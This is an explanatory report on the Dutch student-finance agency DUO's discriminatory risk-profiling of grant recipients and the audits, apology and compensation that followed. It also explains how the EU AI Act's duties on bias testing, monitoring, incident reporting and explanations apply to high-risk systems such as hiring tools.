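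The formula involved no machine learning. Officials and investigators chose the factors around 2010 from experience, common sense and patterns they spotted in lists of students. DUO then set the weights using data on 934 students, but nobody recorded how it had picked those students. If investigators had already been singling out certain groups, the weights would have reflected those choices.

### From score to home visit

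A DUO employee decided who got a visit by working through a list for each region, usually from the highest score down. The employee could see each student's name, address and date of birth. Employees skipped couples and single parents. After 2013 they also skipped student houses, which were hard to check and where earlier visits had found little misuse. An outside firm then visited the chosen students' addresses or questioned neighbours. If DUO concluded that a student did not live there, it reclaimed the extra grant and could add a fine.

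DUO instructed employees to look for students registered near their parents, although those students already received extra points in the score. As a result, students in the same postcode area as their parents had 3.7 times the average score but 8.3 times the average chance of a visit in 2014.

### Public criteria and unnoticed effects

DUO's criteria had been public since 2012, in letters to parliament and court judgments. They showed that a vocational student living very close to their parents would score highly, but not which ethnic groups such students mostly came from. After the childcare benefits scandal, DUO checked whether the profile discriminated directly and concluded it did not. It does not seem to have checked for indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact.

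Algorithm Audit found no sign in the documents DUO supplied that anyone outside the agency had warned it about bias in these criteria. But according to DutchNews.nl's *Student finance body ignored signs of ethnic profiling* (2023), lawyers in two court cases in 2021 and 2022 had told DUO that they suspected ethnic profiling. One student grew suspicious because DUO had emailed its accusation to him and 29 other students, most of whom had an ethnic minority background. A judge later ruled that he did not have to repay the €10,000 that DUO demanded.

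In June 2023, journalists from the Higher Education Press Agency, Investico, NOS op 3 and Trouw published an investigation, according to Cursor's *Compensation for students DUO discriminated against*. They asked 32 lawyers about 376 students accused of misusing the grant, and 97% of those students had a migration background (DutchNews.nl (2024)). Students who hire lawyers are not typical of everyone DUO checked, so this figure could not show how large the disparity was. DUO replied that its algorithm did not use ethnicity or nationality, according to a minister's letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. That was true of the score but did not answer the complaint. The minister stopped the risk-based selection immediately.

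An inquiry that the ministry commissioned from the consultancy PwC reported in March 2024 that the ministry and DUO had failed to evaluate the selection properly or act on earlier warnings. The report says it was already known in 2010 that employees mainly chose vocational students "with a non-Dutch-sounding last name" for visits, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*. Ergin, a member of parliament, asked in the Tweede Kamer what was "indirect" about that.

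### Measuring a disparity without recording ethnicity

DUO has no data on its students' migration background. PwC used figures for postcode areas and concluded that students in areas with many residents of migrant origin had probably received more checks than expected from their scores. Algorithm Audit had rejected that method because students may differ from their neighbours. A student in an area where 40% of residents have a migration background does not necessarily have a 40% chance of having a migration background.

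Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, had better data because it records where residents and their parents were born. DUO sent it the records of the checks, and the office matched them to its own. It returned only totals for groups of more than ten people, rounded to the nearest ten, so neither DUO nor the auditors learned any individual's background. Unlike Meta's method for housing advertisements, this did not involve guessing people's backgrounds from their surnames.

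Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) analyses these totals. The main dataset covers all 248,650 students who received the grant on 1 February 2014. Of these, 71.7% were of Dutch origin and 22.0% had a non-European migration background, meaning they or a parent had been born outside Europe. The rest had a European migration background. DUO selected 2,810 students (1.1%) for a visit, and 63.2% of those selected had a non-European migration background. The percentages in this table were calculated from the published totals and ratios.

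| 2014 | Non-European background | Dutch origin | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk by the score | 28% | 14% | 2.0 |
| Selected for a visit | 3.2% | 0.5% | 6.2 |
| Visited, but no misuse found | 1.3% | 0.4% | 3.0 |

The score made students with a non-European background twice as likely to be rated high-risk because two of its factors, education level and distance from parents, were proxies for background. At the lowest vocational levels, 63.3% of recipients had a non-European background, compared with 13.2% at university. Among students living within a kilometre of their parents, the share was 42.1%, compared with 11.1% among those more than 50 kilometres away. Age partly offset the effect of these two factors because students with a non-European background were older on average.

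Employees then widened the gap. Among students with a high risk score, those with a non-European background were 5.5 times as likely to be selected as those of Dutch origin. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reports a ratio of 1.8 among students with a low risk score. These two ratios are less certain than the overall one, because the numbers selected in the separate risk groups add up to 3,180 instead of 2,810.

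By 2019, the score rated students with a non-European background as high risk slightly less often than students of Dutch origin, largely because many migrants fell into the "unknown" category. Employees still selected students with a non-European background 3.6 times as often as those of Dutch origin, so removing the score alone would have left much of the problem in place. Algorithm Audit found no evidence of prejudice by individual officials. It suggested that instructions such as skipping student houses may have contributed, but it did not investigate the cause.

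### What the figures cannot settle

The totals cover everyone who received the grant on 1 February, so the disparities are not due to sampling error. But they miss students who first received the grant after that date, and they cover only two years in detail. They also include students whose grandparents were migrants in the Dutch-origin group, which hides any discrimination against those students.

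They also cannot show whether some groups misused the grant more often than others. Of the students DUO found misusing it in 2014, 86.3% had a non-European background. Algorithm Audit attributes this largely to excessive checking, since DUO finds more misuse in groups it visits more. However, more visits alone would not raise the share of visits that find misuse. The published figures imply that this share was about 60% for students with a non-European background and less than 20% for those of Dutch origin.

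That gap may exist because misuse was more common among the students selected from one group, or because employees needed stronger grounds for suspicion before selecting them. The visits may also have been unfair. Erasmus Magazine reports that DUO itself had noticed "a certain bias" in the inspectors' reports, but Algorithm Audit could not examine the visits. Objections did not remove the disparity. DUO upheld them equally often for every group, and between 79% and 85% of the students who lodged them in the four years examined had a non-European background.

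Many organisations cannot get official statistics like these. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) tests an alternative on the same data. The alternative is software that repeatedly splits people into clusters with similar characteristics, looking for clusters that the algorithm treats differently. It then checks the differences on records it did not use to form the clusters. The cluster most often rated high risk contained many vocational students and many who lived near their parents, which matched the pattern in the official statistics.

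This was an easy test, because the software formed its clusters from the same characteristics that DUO used to calculate the score. It was bound to find students with high-scoring characteristics, but it could not show that many of them had a non-European background. Holstege and colleagues present the tool as a starting point for human experts, which seems right.

### What random checks revealed about the profile

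DUO and government auditors had also visited randomly chosen students, and found misuse in 3.6% of 387 cases in 2014 and 3.8% of 293 cases in 2017. Visits under the normal, risk-based selection process found misuse in 38.9% of cases in 2014 and 35.3% in 2019, about ten times the rate among randomly chosen students.

That is the best argument for the old method, but it applies to the score and the employees' choices together. To find out whether each factor in the score helped, Algorithm Audit compared misuse rates among the randomly chosen students. Age made no significant difference, while education made a significant difference in 2014 but not in 2017. Some distances, including very long ones, were linked to misuse.

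In a 2024 letter to parliament (Ministerie van OCW, *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap*), the education minister concluded that age and education were not suitable or necessary for predicting misuse. The samples are too small to show that, with about 14 cases of misuse in 2014 and 11 in 2017, so a real link could easily have gone undetected. DUO would need to check about 750 randomly selected students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between misuse rates of 3% and 6%.

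The weak evidence still counts against DUO, because European law can allow a rule that disadvantages a protected group only if the rule is shown to be an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. DUO had used the random checks mainly to estimate how much money it was losing, and had not used them to test the profile for bias.

### Reversing every decision

The government apologised on 1 March 2024, and about 5,000 former and current students later received a personal letter. On 29 October, a court in Overijssel ruled on a student's appeal. It held that the evidence from the check was unlawful because the selection had been discriminatory, and it annulled DUO's decision, which rested only on that evidence.

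Two weeks later the minister, Eppo Bruins, announced that DUO would reverse all fines and reclaimed grants resulting from the risk-based checks between 2012 and June 2023. About 10,000 people qualified. Those who had lost the higher grant but remained registered at the address would also receive the payments they had missed. The government set aside €61 million, of which €47 million was for the students (about €4,700 each) and €14 million was for administration. On the same day, the Dutch data protection authority published its finding that DUO had broken the GDPR, as DataGuidance's *AP finds DUO use of algorithms in education discriminatory* reports.

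DUO would withdraw its decisions in the roughly 80 cases still before the courts. It would also reopen closed cases without waiting for students to ask, including cases where the student had never objected or had lost an appeal. Only 23 people had asked for this by then, so a scheme that relied on requests would probably have missed most of those affected.

### Why nobody has to prove discrimination

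A student could hardly prove that discrimination had led to a particular visit. In 2014, DUO selected about 1,780 students with a non-European background. If it had selected them at the same rate as students of Dutch origin, it would have selected about 290. Roughly 1,490 of the visits were therefore due to the difference in rates, but it is impossible to tell from these statistics which visits those were.

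The minister's legal argument avoids this problem. Every decision depended on evidence from an unlawful selection process, no other evidence existed, and DUO could not find out years later where someone had lived. Bruins therefore expected the courts to annul the decisions, and wrote that forcing students to sue would be wrong. Handling everyone together would also be cheaper than judging thousands of separate requests.

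One objection is that people who deliberately cheated also get their money back. Bruins accepted this and called it undesirable, but said the evidence against them was just as unlawful. Nobody knows how many of them there are. The parliamentary motion *Motie van het lid Boomsma* (Boomsma, 2026) describes compensation as appropriate for people wrongly labelled as fraudsters, but the government's scheme does not test whether recipients were wrongly labelled.

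The scheme also includes students of Dutch origin, who made up about a third of those selected in 2014. The ethnic disparity did not harm this group, but some of these students still faced extra checks because of criteria that DUO had never properly justified. Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* concludes that the system discriminated by socio-economic status as well as race, which would be a reason to include them.

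Repaying everyone seems the better choice here. Requiring individual proof would have excluded many people whom DUO had wrongly accused, and the government had caused the lack of reliable evidence. But this argument depends on the evidence being both unlawful and impossible to replace. It would be weaker if an agency could check the same facts again from independent records.

### Payments and damages by 2026

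DUO wanted to settle the pending requests in January and February 2025, according to Ministerie van OCW's *Herzieningsverzoeken controle uitwonendenbeurs* (2025). It did not make the first reversals and repayments until that September. In April 2026 the new minister, Rianne Letschert, expected the reversals to continue until 2028, so someone fined in 2012 may wait 16 years for the money. Her letter, Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026), does not include the number of people repaid so far.

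Repayment does not cover other harm, such as the mental health problems that many students reported. Letschert accepted that the state was liable for damages and announced a further scheme.

| Group | Approximate number | Offer |
|---|---|---|
| Visited, no fine or reclaimed grant | 12,000 | €500 |
| Visited, with a fine or reclaimed grant | 10,000 | €2,000 plus interest, or an individual assessment |
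| Visited during trials in 2009–2012 | Up to 4,000 | Same amounts, but they must come forward |

People who choose an individual assessment must prove their losses and give up the standard offer, and they may end up with less. Their past conduct may also count against them, which it does not under the standard offer. The government will pay for independent legal help. It expects the scheme to cost €80 million, about half of it for administration, and to finish in 2030. With the earlier €61 million, the remedy will cost about €141 million, including roughly €54 million for administration.

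DUO will handle the claims itself because, Letschert says, it can then send most people their repayment decision and their offer of damages together. This is convenient, but it means that the agency that made the unlawful decisions will also assess the harm they caused, and some students doubt that it can judge the claims objectively.

### After the profile

Since June 2023, DUO has chosen students for checks at random, excluding some vulnerable groups. Everyone else has the same chance of a visit, whatever their background. But if misuse is still as common as in the earlier samples, DUO needs about 27 visits to find one case, compared with fewer than three under the old method. In their letters, neither minister reports how much misuse the new checks have found.

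The ministry sees random selection as temporary. In 2024, Bruins wrote that risk-based checks seemed necessary. Bruins promised to test any new criteria for links with migration background, have independent experts assess the algorithm, and review it regularly once in use. DUO and the ministry were still designing the new process in April 2026. Two months later, a state commission on discrimination and racism advised the government to stop using data-driven profiling in public services altogether, citing DUO as an example (Advalvas' *‘Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude’* (2026)).

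If the ministry brings back risk-based selection, DUO could continue some random checks alongside it. Statistics Netherlands could then compare the backgrounds of the two groups of students every year, and DUO could use the new random sample to test whether each criterion still predicts misuse.

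## The EU AI Act: legal duties for risks that remain

DUO apparently used its selection method for years without checking whether it disadvantaged some ethnic groups. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, should make companies and public bodies look for such failures while a system is in use. The seller of a high-risk system must reduce its risks, judge whether the remaining risks are acceptable, monitor the system and correct it, and the user must help. The Act does not specify how large a disparity may be. Most of these duties don't apply yet because the EU postponed them in July 2026.

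### The law in December 2026

Systems that help decide about jobs, credit, education or welfare are generally high-risk under Annex III of the Act. Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The main duties for hiring systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. Nine days before that, the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which moved the date to December 2027 because technical standards were late and countries were slow to set up their authorities. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the European Commission had wanted the duties to start only once it confirmed the standards were ready, but Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates.

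| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Permission to use sensitive data against bias (Article 4a) | In force since 27 July 2026 |
| Monitoring, incident reports, explanations (Articles 72, 73, 86) | 2 August 2026, not postponed |
| Commission's guidance and template for monitoring | Due by 2 September 2027 |
| Risk management, bias checks, oversight, correction, users' duties (Articles 9, 10, 14, 15, 20, 26) for Annex III systems | 2 December 2027 |
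| The same duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Compliance of older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

The second row is of limited use for now because the three articles concern high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. Someone who demanded an explanation under Article 86 today would probably first have to argue that the right already has any effect.

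The law presumes that a company complies if it follows a standard that the EU has published in its Official Journal. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) noted in July that the delay would give the standards committee time to produce these standards. On 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the work of the bodies writing them more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

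Systems already on sale when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, and the seller can keep supplying new copies of the same system. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could stay exempt from the high-risk rules for years, while a rival launched two months later would have to comply. Replacing the language model behind a tool seems to be a significant change, but slightly adjusting the tool's threshold might not be. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline for compliance, even if their design doesn't change.

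### Judging the remaining risk before sale

If a vendor launches a CV-scoring system in January 2028 and a retailer uses it to choose whom to interview, the vendor is the "provider" under the Act and the retailer is the "deployer".

The first duties fall on the vendor. *Article 9*, in the European Commission's online edition of the amended law, requires the vendor to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The vendor must eliminate or reduce these risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", control those it can't eliminate, and give users the information and, where appropriate, the training they need. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". To provide evidence for that judgment, the vendor must finish testing the system before selling it, using measures and thresholds set in advance. It must repeat the review throughout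 the system's life.

The vendor might decide that women's impact ratio must be at least 0.85, measure 0.88 and judge the remaining risk acceptable. Article 9 sets no minimum ratio, so the vendor could have chosen 0.70 instead, but it would have had to defend that choice as appropriate for hiring.

The duty to reduce risk as far as feasible may be more demanding than the requirement that the remaining risk be judged acceptable. If a modest search would have found an equally accurate model with a ratio of 0.94, an authority could argue that the vendor stopped too early at 0.88, even though 0.88 passed the vendor's own test. The Act does not say how long the vendor must search or how much accuracy it must give up, and Upstart and its monitor could not settle this question either.

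The vendor of a hiring tool assesses its own product and doesn't need outside approval of the judgement before the sale. Of the systems in Annex III, only biometric ones currently involve an outside assessment body. An authority can examine the documents later. If it finds that the vendor neglected these duties, it can order changes, take the system off the market or impose a fine.

### Using sensitive data to find bias

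Under Article 10, the vendor must also examine its data for bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent and correct it. To test for ethnic bias, it needs to know or estimate people's ethnicity, which EU privacy law treats as a special category of data along with health, religion and political opinions. (Sex and age are not special categories, so ordinary privacy rules apply to them.)

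The July 2026 amendment moved the permission to use special categories of personal data into a new Article 4a and extended it to more organisations. The vendor may process this data only where strictly necessary and where other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must restrict access to the data, protect it with measures such as pseudonyms, record why it was needed, and delete it once the bias has been corrected or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. The Commission had proposed the looser test of "necessity", but the EU's data protection authorities asked for strict necessity, as the National Law Review reports, and lawmakers adopted it.

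The retailer may now use sensitive data for the same purpose under the same conditions, but the amendment states that this creates no obligation to look for bias. One condition forbids passing the data to other parties. If applicants state their ethnicity on a voluntary form, the retailer cannot send those answers to the vendor, even though the vendor must correct the model.

The vendor could instead send each applicant's score to the retailer, which would match the scores with its own ethnicity data and return only totals, such as "120 of 400 applicants from this group passed". Totals that cannot identify anyone should fall outside the ban. Statistics Netherlands did something similar for DUO. But the method depends on the retailer's cooperation, and it will not work for groups so small that a total could identify someone.

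### Models that learn from their own decisions

A feedback loop occurs when a system's outputs become its later training data. Suppose men and women apply to the retailer in equal numbers, and the vendor retrains its model on the retailer's hires. If each round of training raises the ratio of men to women among new hires by a fifth, the share of men will rise from 50% to 55% after one round and 71% after five.

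Under Article 15, the vendor of a system that continues to learn after sale must design it to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs. The vendor must also address any feedback loops that remain. Recital 155 describes monitoring after sale as key to handling the risks of such systems. A vendor that retrains its model by hand once a year creates the same feedback loop, but it is less clear that Article 15 covers this case. The bias checks under Article 10 should cover it, because they apply to the training data however the vendor updates the model.

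To find a feedback loop, the vendor can compare each new set of training data with the applicants the data came from. If women are half of the applicants but only 29% of the positive examples, the vendor should find out why before retraining.

### People who check the recommendations

*Article 14*, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the vendor to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya adds that the people assigned to oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the retailer must choose people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

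In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier call this division of responsibility asymmetric because the Act makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, given how readily the professionals in the European Commission's experiment followed a discriminatory system.

Neither article requires the retailer to show that its reviewers reduce a disparity. It could check whether they do by recording the model's recommendation and the recruiter's final decision, then comparing the impact ratios of the two. If the model's ratio is 0.73 and the recruiters' is 0.74, the review has done little to protect women.

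### Monitoring without the customer's data

Once the system is on sale, the vendor must actively collect and analyse data on its performance for as long as it remains in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 72*, this is to check that the system still meets the requirements on risk, data, oversight and accuracy. The vendor must write a monitoring plan, but the Act doesn't specify how often to measure anything, or for which groups. The Commission was originally going to issue a binding template for these plans, but the amendment replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due only three months before the main duties begin.

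The vendor has the scores, but the retailer will hold much of the evidence, including records of who got an interview, who got the job and who did it well. Article 72 refers only to data that "may be provided by deployers". The retailer must monitor the system according to the vendor's instructions and inform the vendor "where relevant", but the Act does not define "relevant".

The vendor can partly solve this by writing better instructions. If the instructions require every customer to calculate selection rates by sex each month and report the totals, a retailer that ignores them may be in breach of its own duty to follow them. A vendor that would rather not discover a problem has a reason to keep its instructions vague, because vague instructions produce little evidence.

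Users may also assume that none of this concerns them. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article for privacy professionals written before the postponement, reports from its author's advisory work that such organisations often describe monitoring as "the vendor's job". But if no customer keeps records, the vendor can't reconstruct them later. The retailer must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months if it controls them. Six months is too short to link a score to a new employee's first annual review, so a retailer that wants to know whether the scores predict good work will have to keep suitable records for longer, as far as privacy law allows.

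Banks and police have some different duties from other users. A bank meets its monitoring duty by following the governance rules for financial services. Police forces don't have to share sensitive operational data with the vendor, but they must document every retrospective face search and submit annual reports on their use of these search systems.

### When the retailer finds a disparity

Suppose the retailer checks its first 2,000 applicants in April 2028 and finds that the system recommended 300 of 1,000 men and 220 of 1,000 women, an impact ratio of 0.73. The gap is about four times what chance would typically produce, and the ratio is well below the 0.85 the vendor had set for itself.

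The retailer has to decide whether this is a risk to fundamental rights. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create such a risk, it must inform the vendor and the national authority without undue delay and stop using the system, even if it has not proved discrimination. However, this gives retailers a reason not to calculate the ratio, because a retailer that reports a disparity loses its screening tool and draws attention to its own hiring. The Act would work better if it required employers to calculate the ratio.

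Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system does not conform with the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The provider must also inform distributors and, where applicable, users. If the system presents a risk, the provider must immediately investigate the causes with the user that reported the risk.

A missed threshold does not automatically mean the system breaks the law. The vendor could reply that the retailer's applicants differ from those in its tests, or that the score measures something the job requires. Either might be true, but the vendor should be able to show it from the applicants' data. If it can't, the missed threshold is good evidence that the vendor's original judgement about the remaining risk no longer holds.

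### Whether it is a serious incident

A stricter timetable applies to serious incidents. Article 3 defines these as incidents or malfunctions that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights. Unlawful discrimination in hiring could count as such a breach.

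The vendor must report a serious incident to the authority in the country where it happened as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The European Commission's *Article 73* sets a deadline of 15 days after the vendor or, where applicable, the user becomes aware of the incident. The deadline is ten days for a death and two for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread infringement, which broadly means a breach that harms people in several EU countries. An early report can be incomplete. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* explains that the authority must take appropriate measures, which may include a recall, within seven days of receiving a report.

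These deadlines suit a sudden failure better than a disparity. When a machine injures someone, the date is known and the harm is obvious. An impact ratio of 0.73 is measured over hundreds of decisions, and it is lawful if the retailer can justify the selection method. The vendor could wait for a court or an equality body to find discrimination before accepting that it was "aware" of a breach. By then, the system might have screened applicants for years. The Commission was due to issue reporting guidance by August 2025 and has consulted on a draft. The final version could help if it explains when a statistical disparity must be reported.

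The lower standard in Article 26 is therefore more useful for fairness problems, since the retailer must suspend the system if it has reason to think a risk may exist. But that duty has no deadline in days, and it depends on someone having checked the system for such problems.

If the incident is reportable, the vendor must investigate and correct the fault, but it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. A sensible order would be to save a copy of the model and its data, inform the authorities, and then retrain.

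### What the applicant can demand

The retailer has to tell applicants that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them. An employer might try to avoid this duty, as in New York, by deciding that the law does not cover its software. Some minor tools in the listed fields are not high-risk, but the vendor has to document its assessment that the tool is not high-risk and register the tool in an EU database.

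An applicant whom the retailer rejects based on the score can then ask for an explanation. The European Commission's *Article 86* entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision, if the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The retailer, not the vendor, must give the explanation. The article sets no deadline for an answer, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right.

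The Act's right to an explanation is most useful where a person makes the final decision, because the privacy-law right that CK relied on in Austria covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. But according to a commentary published by AlgoSoc, the Act's right is likely to have limited practical effect, partly because it remains secondary to the privacy-law right. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that an explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively.

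With an explanation, the rejected applicant would learn which facts in the CV lowered the score and whether the recruiter looked at anything else. The retailer may know what the recruiter looked at but not what lowered the score. It needs the vendor's help to give a faithful answer, so it should secure that help in the contract before it starts using the system. The applicant can also complain to the authority, but the Act gives no right to a new decision or compensation. The applicant has to seek those under other law, such as the rules on discrimination.

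### Fines and supervisors

A user that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to Standard Intelligence's *Deployer handbook*. The same ceiling applies to the vendor's main duties. The limit is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones, so a large vendor with a turnover of €2 billion could face a fine of up to €60 million. Each country sets its own penalty for violating the right to an explanation, which this ceiling does not cover.

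National authorities will supervise most hiring systems. They received their enforcement powers in August 2026, but an authority can use them only once its government has set it up. If the vendor, or a company in the same group, also developed the general-purpose model behind the tool, the Commission's AI Office supervises the vendor instead. The office can inspect premises, order access to the system, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, or about €274,000 for the same vendor. The retailer remains under its national authority. If that authority suspects the vendor, it can ask the AI Office to act, and the office must say within four months whether it will.

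### Why the Act sets no acceptable level of disparity

The Act sets no numerical standard for fairness, and there is a good argument for this. It covers hiring, credit, exams, border control and medical devices, and no single measure of fairness suits them all, because the most harmful kind of mistake differs between uses.

Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, shows that fixed limits also often flag chance differences in small groups and miss substantial ones in large groups. Suppose two groups of 20 applicants each have a true pass rate of 50%. Chance alone will push the impact ratio below 0.8 about 46% of the time. Now suppose two groups of 20,000 have pass rates of 60% and 50%. The ratio is 0.83, so the system passes, although 2,000 more people in the second group would have passed at the first group's rate. Ferrara proposes statistical tests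 that adapt to group size and identify when a group is too small to support a conclusion.

A standard for hiring could specify which groups to compare, how many applicants are enough, and what size of gap requires an investigation. Standards can deal with such details better than a general law. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* also relies on harmonised standards and further guidance to put the Act's safeguards into practice.

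This justifies leaving a numerical limit out of the Act, but it does not justify letting the vendor alone choose one. Until suitable standards exist, the company that profits from selling the system decides how much disparity is acceptable, and it does not have to publish the figure. Standards might not change this if they describe only how to choose a limit. Requiring vendors to publish their chosen measure, threshold and results for each group would work in any field and let customers compare products.

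Under Article 77 of the amended Act, public bodies that enforce equality law can ask the national authority for documents that companies keep under the Act. The authority must obtain them from the vendor or the retailer if necessary. An equality body investigating the retailer could therefore learn that the vendor had set its limit at 0.85, and ask why nobody acted when the ratio fell to 0.73.
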